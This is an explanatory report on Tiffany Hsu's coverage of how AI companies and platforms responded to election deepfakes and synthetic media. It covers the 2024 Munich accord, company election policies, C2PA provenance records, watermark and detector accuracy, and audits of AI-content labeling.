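# Tiffany Hsu's reporting on how platforms and AI companies responded to synthetic media

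## Tiffany Hsu's beat and the problem the companies faced

Tiffany Hsu is a technology reporter at The New York Times who covers misinformation, the people who spread it, and the attempts to stop them. Some of her reporting is about how technology companies have responded to images, audio and video made with AI. OpenAI, Google, Meta, TikTok, X and others made promises about this material, many in the run-up to the 2024 US presidential election.

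Hsu was a business reporter before she covered misinformation. At The Los Angeles Times she wrote about the California economy, retail, and the food and beverage industry. She moved to New York in 2015, earned an MBA at Columbia University and joined The New York Times in 2017. She started there on breaking business news, according to the hiring memo that Talking Biz News published. She later covered media and advertising, where she was already writing about computer-generated influencers, and she and her colleague Sheera Frenkel won a Mirror Award for their reporting on misleading information about vaccines and masks. In 2022 her editors moved her to the team covering misinformation. One of her early jobs there was debunking rumors about the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, according to a second memo her editors wrote, also on Talking Biz News.

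According to *Tiffany Hsu*, a short profile by the free-expression group PEN America, she covers conspiracy theories, influence campaigns and deepfake forums, as well as the defenses against them, including fact-checking, content moderation, AI detection tools and regulation. Her beat extends beyond AI. The Japan Times' *Tiffany Hsu* page, which collects some of her syndicated work, lists a story on Chinese disinformation in Taiwan and another on what happened to trust in tweets once Twitter's check marks stopped authenticating accounts.

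### Synthetic media and deepfakes

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI has made or substantially altered, though institutions define the category slightly differently. The nonprofit Partnership on AI's voluntary guidelines, *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023), mainly cover highly realistic audio and visual content. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, uses the broader term "synthetic content", which also includes text.

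A deepfake is a type of synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Hsu's use of the term has shifted in emphasis from technique to deception. In The New York Times' *As deepfakes flourish, countries struggle with response* (2023), she described deepfake technology as software for swapping faces, voices and other characteristics to make digital forgeries. In 2026 she told her colleague Glueck, in *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*, that the word usually means "a deceptive image or video of a real person".

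The later definition is more useful because the same software has honest uses. Hsu's 2023 story describes a Dutch police force that made a video likeness of a 13-year-old murder victim to revive a cold case. The police did not intend viewers to think the boy was alive.

Two political campaigns from 2023 show the difference between deepfakes and other synthetic media. Anthony Furey, a candidate for mayor of Toronto, illustrated his platform with AI images of the city. People noticed only because one of the women in them had three arms, according to CP24's *Three-armed person mistakenly exposes AI-generated images in Toronto mayoral platform* (2023). That image wasn't a deepfake, because the woman didn't exist. Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign used AI-made photos of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, an example mentioned in CTV News' *Here's how AI is being used in elections*. Those were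 deepfakes, because both men are real and the hug never happened.

Satire is harder to classify. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) compares the cartoonish AI ads for Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, to memes rather than deepfakes. A company writing a rule has to decide how to treat satire that deceives only the viewers who miss the joke.

### Who makes it and who spreads it

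A fake video usually involves at least two companies, because someone makes it with one firm's tool and posts it on another's service. NIST describes this as a pipeline that runs from creation through publication to consumption, with different actors at each stage. AI companies such as OpenAI are involved in creation. Platforms such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X handle publication and much of what the audience then sees.

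The split matters because each side lacks information or power that the other has. An AI company knows that its tool produced a file but can't track the file once the user downloads it. A platform can see the file spreading and can remove it, but may not know how the uploader made it. If an AI company hides a signal in every image its tool produces, the signal helps a Facebook user only if someone downstream can read it and shows the user the result.

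Many companies both build synthetic media tools and distribute what people make with them. Google and Meta build generators and also run some of the largest platforms, so Partnership on AI lists social media platforms as both builders and distributors. The launch partners for its guidelines included OpenAI, a builder, and TikTok, a distributor. By 2025, OpenAI was also distributing AI video through its own TikTok-style app, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

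A company in either position has roughly three things it can do.

A company can limit what its tools will produce. In early examples from Hsu's January 2023 story, Google had stopped people from using Colaboratory, its data analysis service, to train systems that generate deepfakes, and the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion had made it harder to create nude pictures. The appeal of such limits is that they take effect before any harm is done, but they apply only to the company's own tools, and the company can remove them. The Columbia Journalism Review reported a year after the 2024 election that Google and OpenAI had not allowed images and videos of public figures at the time of the election, but that AI companies were quietly abandoning such guardrails.

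A company can mark what its tool produces. Partnership on AI's guidelines distinguish direct disclosure, which a viewer sees or hears, such as a label, from indirect disclosure, which is stored in the file for software to find. Indirect disclosure includes invisible watermarks and the signed provenance records of C2PA, an industry standard. The case for marking is partly that people often misjudge videos without it. Hsu reported that when RAND, a research organization, asked more than 3,000 people to pick out the manipulated videos in a set, they were wrong more than a third of the time. Several dozen Carnegie Mellon students studying machine learning still got more than 20% wrong. The case against marking is that the people with the most reason to deceive also have the most reason to remove the mark. Hsu reported that deepfake creators were already removing watermarks and altering metadata.

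A company can also set rules for what people may post or advertise. When Hsu wrote that story, Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Reddit all banned deepfakes intended to mislead. A platform can apply such a rule to a file from any tool, even if the tool's maker has made no commitments. But to enforce it, the platform has to find the file and judge what the uploader intended. A disclosure rule requires advertisers to state that they used AI, so the platform doesn't have to search for the files but relies on advertisers to be honest.

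Most places did not require companies to do any of this. Partnership on AI told the companies that joined its effort it would not audit or certify them, and asked each for one case example or analysis a year. The Munich accord, the pledge on election deepfakes that followed in February 2024, was also voluntary.

### The call for guardrails in June 2023

Hsu's story of 25 June 2023, written with Steven Lee Myers, shows where things stood before most of the promises. Its headline appears on CSET's *A.I.'s Use in Elections Sets Off a Scramble for Guardrails* (2023), a notice from the Georgetown research center whose fellow Josh A. Goldstein was among the experts in the article. The story's opening claim, as excerpted in Political Wire's *AI in Elections Sets Off a Scramble for Guardrails* (2023), was that a "slow drip" of AI-written fundraising emails and AI-made promotional images had become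 a "steady stream" within a few months, and that this was rewriting the political playbook for democracies around the world.

Besides the Toronto and DeSantis images, there was a fabricated recording of Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor of Chicago. A Twitter account posing as a news outlet posted it on 27 February, the eve of the election, and Kahn (2023) opened a Fortune article on AI and the coming presidential race with the case. Less visibly, operatives in both US parties were using AI to identify donors and voters, according to Committee on House Administration Democrats' *How AI is already changing the 2024 election* (2023), in which a Republican digital marketer predicted an "AI election" more disruptive than the Facebook elections of 2008 and 2012.

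Still, these incidents can't show how common the practice was. For better numbers in a later study, *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) ran AI detectors on text and images collected from the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025. Detectable AI content rose significantly over that period, and campaigns often didn't disclose that they had used it.

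That supports the direction of the 2023 story but doesn't settle how much of the material was worrying. The count includes ordinary campaign text that a chatbot drafted, and detectors make mistakes. The data also come from campaigns' own channels, so they would not include a fake like the Vallas recording, which a stranger posted.

In June 2023, election researchers, lawmakers and political consultants, who were potential customers for the technology, called for guardrails such as legislation to rein in synthetic ads. Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, had already proposed a broader bill in 2019 and again in 2021 that would have required deepfakes to carry watermarks or identifying labels, but it did not come to a vote either time. Bloomberg Government's *AI Disinformation Drives Lawmaker Fears About 2024 'Wild West'* reported that Democrats wanted limits on AI in campaigns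 and Republicans were slow to sign on.

Party politics was one obstacle to regulation. In January, Hsu had also reported doubts about whether laws would work at all or target the right content. Marc Berman, a California legislator who had sponsored some of the few existing state rules, knew of no lawsuits or fines under them, although he said one app had dropped its Trump imitation because of one of his laws. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that government rules would almost always restrict harmless speech along with harmful speech. His organization wanted lawmakers to leave deepfakes to the technology companies or to existing laws, such as those on fraud and defamation.

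Greene's side largely got its way in Washington, if only by default. As late as September 2026, Axios described federal legislation as "essentially nonexistent", though many states had passed disclosure requirements by then. In 2023, the lack of federal law left much to company policy. Tech Brew (2023) reported that Tammy Patrick of the National Association of Election Officials expected old tricks, such as false information about when and how to vote, to come back stronger, and that election officials were relying on platforms to anticipate the trouble.

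The companies' policies were patchy. OpenAI prohibited the use of its tools for campaigning or lobbying by "generating high volumes of campaign materials", a limit on quantity that did little to address a single well-made fake. Google did not announce that it would require clear disclaimers on AI-generated election ads until around September, some months after Hsu and Myers's story.

In February 2024, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, criticized the company's rule on manipulated video. The board's co-chair, Michael McConnell, said the policy "makes little sense", according to Michigan Public (2024). The rule applied only to videos made with AI that showed people saying things they never said. It didn't cover audio, or videos altered to show people doing things they never did.

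Those gaps are large when compared with the cases from 2023. The rule as McConnell described it would not have covered the Trump and Fauci pictures, which were still images of something the two men never did, or the Vallas fake, which was a voice.

### Reading a reporter's views

In her January 2023 story, in the copy that Khaleej Times ran, Hsu reports several opinions that are her sources' rather than her own. She cites a California lawyer who wrote in a law journal that certain deepfake rules are "functionally unenforceable", and Jared Mondschein, a physical scientist at RAND, who described an arms race between people who make deepfakes and people who detect them. She also quotes both Clarke, who wanted a federal labeling law, and Greene, who thought government interference was the wrong remedy, so she can't have agreed with everyone she quoted.

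Hsu makes some claims in the same article without citing a source. She writes early on that in most of the world "authorities can't do much about it", and later warns that laws or bans may not easily contain a technology designed to keep improving. She is responsible for these claims, but they summarize her reporting and are weak evidence of what she would like a government or a company to do.

Hsu gives her own views in interviews. In her 2026 conversation with Glueck, she said it was "debatable" whether state deepfake laws are effective, and that the technology was improving too fast for detection services or legislation to keep up. Mondschein had told her much the same in 2023, when he doubted that any amount of legislation would be effective without better detection.

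Hsu shares the byline on many of the articles. Her regular co-authors on this subject are Myers and Stuart Thompson, her colleagues on the misinformation team, and Cade Metz, who covers AI for the Times. Other papers republish Times stories and sometimes drop the reporters' names, which makes the credit harder to follow. The January 2023 story appears under Hsu's name on Asharq Al-Awsat's *Tiffany Hsu* page, while the Khaleej Times version ends with a credit to The New York Times. The Japan Times's author pages for Hsu and Myers both list an October 2024 article about an address in Iceland shared by some of the web's sketchiest sites.

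Some Times stories on synthetic media come from reporters outside this group. Mike Isaac, for example, wrote the paper's report on Meta's February 2024 proposal for labeling AI content.

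## The February 2024 Munich accord on election deepfakes

Twenty technology companies jointly pledged at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024 to deal with AI-made content that could deceive voters. The New York Times covered the pledge that day in "In Big Election Year, A.I.'s Architects Move Against Its Misuse". Hsu and Cade Metz probably wrote the article, although republished copies such as the blog post *AI Architects Move Against Misuse In 2024 Elections* (2024) leave out the byline.

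The story described the pledge as one of several recent steps by AI companies. It reported that the signatories had agreed to work together on detection tools, among other things, but had not called for a ban on AI election content. The reporters themselves thought it unclear how well any of the limits would work while the same industry kept developing stronger tools. OpenAI had unveiled Sora, which generates realistic video, the day before. Oren Etzioni, the founder of TrueMedia, a nonprofit that identified political disinformation, told them that the defenders were already behind and needed tools that worked in real time.

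### What the companies signed

The pledge, the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), is about "Deceptive AI Election Content". It defines this as convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that "deceptively fake or alter the appearance ..." of candidates, election officials and other key people in an election, or that give voters false information about when, where and how they can vote.

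This definition is much broader than the Meta rule that the Oversight Board criticized the same month. The accord would cover the pictures of Trump hugging Fauci and the fake recording of Paul Vallas. But it leaves out text, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling place. It also excludes research models and products meant mainly for business customers.

The signatories made eight commitments:

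1. Develop and use technology to reduce the risks, such as watermarks, signed provenance records or detectors, and work toward attaching machine-readable information to realistic content from their models.
2. Assess their models to understand how people might use them to make deceptive election content.
3. Seek to detect such content on their platforms when it is public and could pass as real.
4. Seek to "appropriately address" what they detect, for instance by publishing policies or adding context.
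5. Share best practices with each other and explore ways to share tools and technical signals.
6. Tell the public how they deal with such content.
7. Continue to consult civil society groups, academics and other experts.
8. Support efforts to educate the public.

The accord's commitments use weak verbs. A company that looked for deepfakes and found none would have kept the third commitment, and one that found a deepfake and left it up with a note could claim to have kept the fourth.

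Under the accord, platforms should consider context when deciding how to respond, and in particular safeguard "educational, documentary, artistic, satirical, and political expression". Satire and political speech aren't exempt outright, and each platform must decide the hard cases itself. For example, a campaign that posts a fake picture of its opponent can always call the picture political expression, and the accord has no test for when that defense fails.

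The companies promised to take these steps "through 2024", the only date in the commitments. The accord has no interim deadlines, measurable targets, outside audits, or penalties for a company that does nothing. The companies also promised to act "in line with their own policies and practices", so a signatory with a lax policy didn't have to tighten it.

### Objections and the companies' defense

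Critics noticed most of this on the first day. In *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, O'Brien and Swenson (2024) of the Associated Press called the accord "largely symbolic" and noted that the companies did not commit to ban or remove deepfakes. They suggested that the vagueness had helped attract such a varied group. X was one of the most surprising signatories because its owner, Elon Musk, had sharply cut its moderation teams. The image generator Midjourney did not sign. According to the NPR report that Michigan Public carried, the accord mostly described work the companies were already doing, such as trying to detect and label AI content.

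Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center told the AP that the accord's language wasn't as strong as one might have expected, but gave the companies some credit because they had an interest in keeping their tools from undermining elections. The advocacy group Free Press was harsher, and put "More Empty Promises" in the headline of its statement, *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that works on voting, objected that the accord left out text.

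Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist who co-founded the Integrity Institute, called the accord a "positive step" but wanted platforms to stop building recommendation systems that put engagement above all else. That change would affect how far any falsehood spreads, whether or not someone made it with AI. The accord acknowledges that people can use "cheapfakes", or traditional manipulations, for the same purposes as AI-generated fakes, but its eight commitments don't cover them.

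Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made the main argument for a voluntary pact. He told the AP that no company, government or civil society group could handle the technology alone, and that the accord shouldn't be a "straitjacket" because each company "quite rightly" had its own content policies. He also thought it hopeless to try to find and remove everything that might mislead someone. In the Munich Security Conference's (2024) launch statements, Google's Kent Walker added the commercial reason that digital abuse could threaten AI's "generational opportunity" to improve economies.

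Clegg had a point about content policies, because the signatories included a video service and a chip maker, which can't follow the same rules. But those differences don't explain the accord's lack of reporting requirements. Each company could still have published how many election deepfakes it found and what it did about them.

### The limits companies set on their own

The Times story described steps by individual companies that were more specific than the accord. In January, OpenAI said it would forbid people from using its tools to build chatbots that pose as real people or institutions. Google said it would stop its chatbot Bard, soon renamed Gemini, from responding to certain election-related prompts.

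SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to roll out new features for combating election misinformation* (2024) reported that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced its election measures on the day it signed the accord. The company prohibited the use of its technology for political campaigning and lobbying, and said it would warn or suspend users who broke the rule. It also planned a trial that would send Americans with voting questions to TurboVote, a service from the nonprofit Democracy Works. The company explained that it didn't train Claude often enough for the chatbot to give reliable, current facts about particular elections.

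Outsiders could check some of these promises, unlike most of those in the accord. For example, anyone could ask Bard about an election and see whether it declined to answer. The rules also covered chatbot answers, which the accord left out.

In January 2024, election officials and AI researchers met at Columbia University and put basic voting questions to five language models, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Fortune (2024) reported that all five failed to varying degrees. In *Elon Musk's Grok Spreads False Election Information*, the Brennan Center's Clapman (2024) described how Grok, the chatbot on X, falsely told users that July that Kamala Harris could not move to the top of the Democratic ticket. X had signed the accord in February, but the accord didn't cover Grok's mistake because it was text.

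Google and OpenAI seem to have kept their promises about chatbots in 2024. *Adaptation and Innovation* (Linzer, Zommer and Vesteinsson, 2025), a report on AI in that year's elections from the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, records that Google restricted Gemini's answers to election questions and that OpenAI announced ChatGPT would redirect people who asked about voting ahead of certain elections. The report also notes that platforms and AI developers had recently cut their trust and safety teams when they ran their election programs.

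### What the signatories reported

The accord eventually had 27 signatories. The fullest assessment of them is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It drew on three chances companies had to describe their progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website that September, and the Brennan Center's own request in December.

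Eighty-five percent of the companies gave Warner some information. Fewer than half submitted an update for the website or answered the Brennan Center. When companies responded, they addressed an average of 66.4 percent of the eight commitments, even though one of the eight was to be transparent with the public.

The Brennan Center rated the reports as showing that each company had met, partly met or not met each commitment, then kept the best of the three ratings. On that basis, Google met all eight commitments, Meta and Microsoft six each, Amazon five and Anthropic four, according to the Brennan Center (2025) company tables. NetApp, a data storage company, submitted nothing and met none.

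Some companies reported substantial work. ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software, said its "no-go voices" safeguard stopped people from imitating active political candidates. LinkedIn labeled images and videos that carried C2PA records. Microsoft reported about 150 training sessions on AI and elections, with 4,700 participants. X, by contrast, told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but didn't explain how.

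These scores measure how well companies reported their work, which may differ a good deal from how well they did it. The methodological appendix, the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), explains that the researchers accepted the companies' claims as truthful without checking them independently. The scores could therefore be too high or too low. Google's perfect score is based on its own claims. Microsoft failed the commitment to assess its models because its submissions didn't mention an assessment, though it may have done one. Almost two-thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that hadn't submitted a report.

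Nobody outside the companies can say how many election deepfakes the accord stopped. The Brennan Center blamed the accord's design, which had no agreed metrics and gave outside groups no way to audit the companies' claims. It recommended that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits.

### The 78 deepfakes

By most accounts, 2024 did not bring the flood of deceptive deepfakes that many people had predicted. The best-known study of that year's cases points to an explanation other than the accord.

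Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, analyzed all 78 cases in WIRED's database of AI use in elections around the world. They sorted the cases by whether someone intended to deceive, then estimated what it would have cost to make the deceptive ones without AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their analysis as *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*.

Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Their title uses the word "deepfakes" loosely, since the cases include chatbots that gave wrong answers. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of these they were apparently trying to improve their materials rather than mislead anyone. One California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. The other 39 cases were deceptive, including four financial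 scams that used deepfakes of politicians. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that in every case, a person could have made similar content without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars.

Their best-known example is the robocall that imitated President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024 and urged people not to vote. The call was a fixed recording, so a human impersonator could have made it about as easily. The Federal Communications Commission fined the perpetrator $6 million under robocall rules that apply whether or not a call uses AI.

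Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, which found that cheap fakes appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in the misinformation it documented about the 2024 US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. In India, someone used an ordinary video editor to remove the word "not" from a video of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict victory for his opponent, Narendra Modi.

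Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that political misinformation is mainly a problem of demand. People seek out and share claims that fit what they already believe, and they don't need a convincing fake to do so. If that's right, a pledge about AI-generated content could leave most of the problem in place even if it worked perfectly.

The evidence is good enough to rule out a deluge of election deepfakes, but it has gaps. The authors acknowledge that the database may be missing many cases, and a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, covering a somewhat longer period, had 133 entries. Lists of known cases tend to miss fakes that circulate in private messages or target minor candidates. In her chapter on Mexico for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Laura Zommer found that AI was less important than many had predicted but did affect candidates, particularly in local elections.

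The cost estimate is also limited, because a few hundred dollars per fake is little for one but a lot for a thousand. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that distribution is the main constraint, since extra fakes compete for the same people's attention. That seems persuasive for a presidential race full of competing messages, but less so for a town council race, where one recording might be the only thing voters hear about a candidate that week.

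The Brennan Center wrote of the same year that the threat was "far from overstated". It accepted that no direct evidence showed AI disinformation changing the outcome of a major election, but argued that the damage to the information environment was harder to measure. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study based on interviews with 72 people in two places with heavy computational propaganda, takes a middle position. It agrees that deceptive use fell short of researchers' expectations, but argues that the focus on deception hides many other political uses of AI.

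### The 2026 midterms

The companies' commitments expired at the end of 2024. The Munich Security Conference held a discussion with signatories in Rio de Janeiro that November and a roundtable on the accord's future in February 2025. The conference's account of the accord lists no renewal. In March 2025, Linzer wrote that the end of the commitments was part of an "absence of leadership" on threats to reliable information.

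The companies published separate plans for the 2026 US midterms. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared them that June. OpenAI said it would use Democracy Works for voting information and the Associated Press for results. It was adding C2PA records and SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, to the media its tools generated, and it decided not to accept political ads. It also prohibited "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, but seemed open to other uses by campaigns, even though its formal policy still banned any use for political campaigning.

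Anthropic again directed users to TurboVote and kept several prohibitions on election misuse. It also described tests of how its models responded to improper election requests, including some to run campaigns autonomously. It had little to promise about deepfakes because its models don't generate images, audio or video.

Google added SynthID watermarks to its generators' output and offered politicians a YouTube tool that detects their likeness. But it didn't discuss safeguards to stop people from making deceptive content with those generators in its election statement. Bernard also found that Gemini was answering election-related questions again, after Google dropped a 2024 restriction that had been easy to verify but was also easy to remove.

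Other signatories had less to show. Bernard found no updated plan from Microsoft and no information from Meta about safeguards on its own AI models. xAI, the maker of Grok, had no clear election policies. The leading AI labs had opened election war rooms by election day, 3 November. *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (Newton, 2026) called these an "old playbook".

Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, wrote that election officials now feared fabricated evidence of fraud more than a fake candidate ad. Los Angeles County's registrar had reported that someone used AI during California's June primary to manipulate public footage of ballot counting. The Munich definition would cover such a video if it faked the actions of election officials, but it might not cover a fake that showed only a tampered ballot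 box or voting machine.

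## Marking and detecting AI-generated content

Google joined the steering committee of C2PA, the coalition behind the technical standard for signed provenance records, on 8 February 2024 (C2PA, 2024). Eight days later, companies promised in the Munich accord to work toward this kind of marking. The New York Times' *Google Joins Effort to Help Spot Content Made With A.I* (2024) reported that Google's plan resembled one Meta had announced two days earlier. Hsu covers this subject, but she may not have written the article, since versions on other sites, such as RightsTech's *Google Joins Industry Effort to Flag Content Made With A.I*, carry no byline.

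The story compared C2PA's records to a "nutrition label" that identifies when and how someone produced or altered a file. Meta was building tools to find these records in images uploaded to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and to label those images automatically, according to Axios' *Inside the battle to label digital content as AI-generated media spreads* (2024). The same week, OpenAI said it would add the records to images from ChatGPT and its image generator, DALL-E 3, which would in principle allow Meta to label them.

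*OpenAI launches tool to detect deepfake content by its image generator*, a Times story by Metz and Hsu from 7 May 2024, reported that OpenAI was sharing a detector with a small group of disinformation researchers. The company said the tool correctly identified 98.8 percent of DALL-E 3 images but wasn't designed to catch images from other popular generators, such as Midjourney.

OpenAI made modest claims for its deepfake detector. Sandhini Agarwal, one of its safety and policy researchers, told the reporters "there is no silver bullet" against deepfakes. Her quote appears in a longer copy of the story, The Star's *OpenAI releases ‘deepfake’ detector to disinformation researchers* (2024). Metz and Hsu themselves wrote that the detector might help but wouldn't solve the problem, and that a tool driven by probabilities can never be perfect. OpenAI was also joining C2PA's steering committee and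 developing watermarks for AI-generated sound.

### How a C2PA record works

A C2PA record, which the coalition calls a Content Credential, is a signed note inside a file. For an image that someone makes in ChatGPT, the process goes roughly like this:

1. OpenAI's software writes a record that lists the tool and what it did. The record includes a standard code for AI-generated content, from a vocabulary maintained by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.
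2. The software computes a digital fingerprint of the image, adds it to the record, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature, but only someone with the key can produce it.
3. The record travels inside the file. If the user edits the image with a tool that supports C2PA, the tool updates the record. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) gives the example of a caterpillar picture to which a user adds a Santa hat. The updated record shows both the original generation and the edit.
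4. When someone posts the image, the platform's software can look for a record, check that the fingerprint still matches and that it trusts the signer, and find the code for AI. The platform then decides whether to show viewers a label.

Viewers can also check a file on a public verification page. If someone edited the file in a way that doesn't meet the C2PA specification, the page shows a "missing" or "incomplete" marker, according to Popular Science's *Google wants to fight deepfakes with a special badge*.

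A valid record is good evidence of where a file came from, but it doesn't show that the picture is true, since a real photograph with a valid record can still carry a false caption. A missing record means very little, because most files never had one. OpenAI says people can make deceptive content without this information or remove it, but can't easily fake it.

### Watermarks and detectors

A watermark is part of the content. Google's SynthID changes an image's pixels in ways that people can't see but software can detect, as Dave Vorhaus of Google explained in a statement to the US Senate soon after the tool's launch. A watermark usually carries much less information than a C2PA record, so it can identify an image as AI-made but won't list the edits.

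Records and watermarks both have to be there from the start, but a detector is useful for files that have neither. It is a program that has learned statistical differences between AI-generated images and others, and it can only estimate how likely an image is to have come from a generator.

People can remove records deliberately or lose them by accident as they pass files around. In a case study for Partnership on AI (2024), OpenAI gave these weaknesses as its reason for building a detector. It wrote that few browsers and platforms had adopted metadata, and that motivated people could evade watermarks fairly easily.

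Two years later, marking was again central to OpenAI's plan. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explained that the company was pairing SynthID with C2PA records because the watermark could still identify an image after the record was gone. It also previewed a public tool that checks uploaded images for both. The tool covers only OpenAI's own output, and the result is inconclusive if it finds no mark. In July 2026, OpenAI extended the watermark and the tool to audio.

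Other companies offer the public less. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, looked for detection tools from thirteen companies in August 2026. It found tools from six and fooled all but one.

### What 98.8 percent means

A detector that catches 98.8 percent of DALL-E 3 images can still be wrong about many of the images it flags. How many depends on how often it flags other images by mistake and how common DALL-E 3 images are among the images it checks.

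OpenAI reported in its announcement that less than about 0.5 percent of images made without AI triggered false alarms. It gave the success rate as roughly 98 percent, slightly below the figure in the Times. Both figures came from the company's own testing of an early version.

Suppose a platform runs the detector on a million images. One percent of them, or 10,000, come from DALL-E 3, and people made the other 990,000 without AI. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, the results are:

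| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 images | 9,880 | 120 | 10,000 |
| Images made without AI | 4,950 | 985,050 | 990,000 |
| Total | 14,830 | 985,170 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 67 percent of the images the detector flagged (9,880 of 14,830) come from DALL-E 3. The rest are false alarms, so a platform that labeled every flagged image would put an AI label on almost 5,000 genuine images.

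The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent is an upper limit, so the real share may be higher. It would be about 91 percent if the false-alarm rate were 0.1 percent, and about 96 percent if the rate stayed at 0.5 percent but a tenth of the images came from DALL-E 3.

OpenAI found that the detector also flagged 5 to 10 percent of images from other generators. If 100,000 of the million images came from other companies' tools, they would add between 5,000 and 10,000 flags, and only 41 to 51 percent of all flagged images would come from DALL-E 3. The extra flags would still be on AI-made images. The bigger problem is that the detector would miss 90 to 95 percent of other generators' images. The absence of a flag therefore suggests that an image probably didn't come from DALL-E 3, but it is almost no evidence of whether the image is AI-made.

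OpenAI raised the same concern about text watermarks in an August 2024 update. It wrote that even a low false-positive rate produces many false positives across large volumes of text. It expected signed metadata to avoid the problem, because a valid signature doesn't appear by chance.

### How platforms label ordinary posts

Meta, TikTok and YouTube all combine what uploaders tell them with what their own software finds.

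YouTube asks creators about "AI use" when they upload a video. It labels the video if they answer "yes" and records a "no" as the creator's assertion that the video doesn't meet the threshold for disclosure, according to PPC Land's *YouTube shifts generative AI labels to spots viewers will actually see*. Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos* (2026) reported that in 2026 YouTube also began to detect and label AI videos whose creators hadn't disclosed anything.

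An AI label doesn't hurt a video in YouTube's recommendations or stop it from earning money, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026). That gives creators less reason to hide their use of AI, and limits the damage when YouTube's software labels a real video by mistake. YouTube has a separate process for people who want a deepfake of themselves taken down. In May 2026 it opened that process to all adults, though at first it covered only faces, not cloned voices.

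TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI-generated content. Since May 2024, it has also read C2PA records on uploads from other tools, according to Billo's advertiser guide *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026).

Meta lets users disclose AI content and checks the files they upload for marks of it. But its automatic labels have also appeared on Instagram pictures that photographers insisted they had taken themselves, according to The Verge Today.

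In *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, Mantzarlis (2025) thought platforms were accepting that they would miss much of the AI content made with other companies' tools, while shifting responsibility for disclosure onto users. He wrote this before YouTube introduced automatic labels.

### Indicator's audits

In an October 2025 audit for Indicator, Mantzarlis and Nasha Dutta tested whether the platforms kept their promises. Over three weeks, the two published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or about 33 percent.

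Pinterest did best but labeled only 55 percent of the AI images. TikTok labeled only the AI videos made with its own in-app tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, which is harder to excuse than missing content from another company's generator, because each company controlled both the tool and the platform.

Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings. They declined to comment on the record, but said labeling was a work in progress. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI didn't respond. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind C2PA, acknowledged that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally, without showing anything to users.

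For a second audit, published in March 2026, Mantzarlis made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, then posted them on the same five platforms. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives the results by platform, and IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) explains many of the failures:

| Platform | AI content labeled, March 2026 | Which companies' content it recognized |
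|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All from Google and OpenAI, none from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI and Meta, but not Google |
| YouTube | About 50% | All from OpenAI, but missed images from Meta |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed images from Meta |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Some images from Meta |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognized content from two of the three companies, which fits their scores of 67 percent. OpenAI and Google both attached C2PA records but used different versions of the standard, and Pinterest's software could read only OpenAI's simpler one. Meta instead put the code for AI-generated content in ordinary photo metadata, which LinkedIn didn't check. Instagram checked that metadata but apparently ignored C2PA records, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee and had said in 2024 that it would read them. The Verge Today, however, reported that Instagram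 checks for C2PA information. Both could be true if Instagram reads the records without showing a label, as Parsons said some platforms do.

As a fix, IPTC proposes that every generator mark its files in both ways. That seems easy to do, which makes it hard to blame the failures on a deep technical obstacle. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, went further and said the results confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

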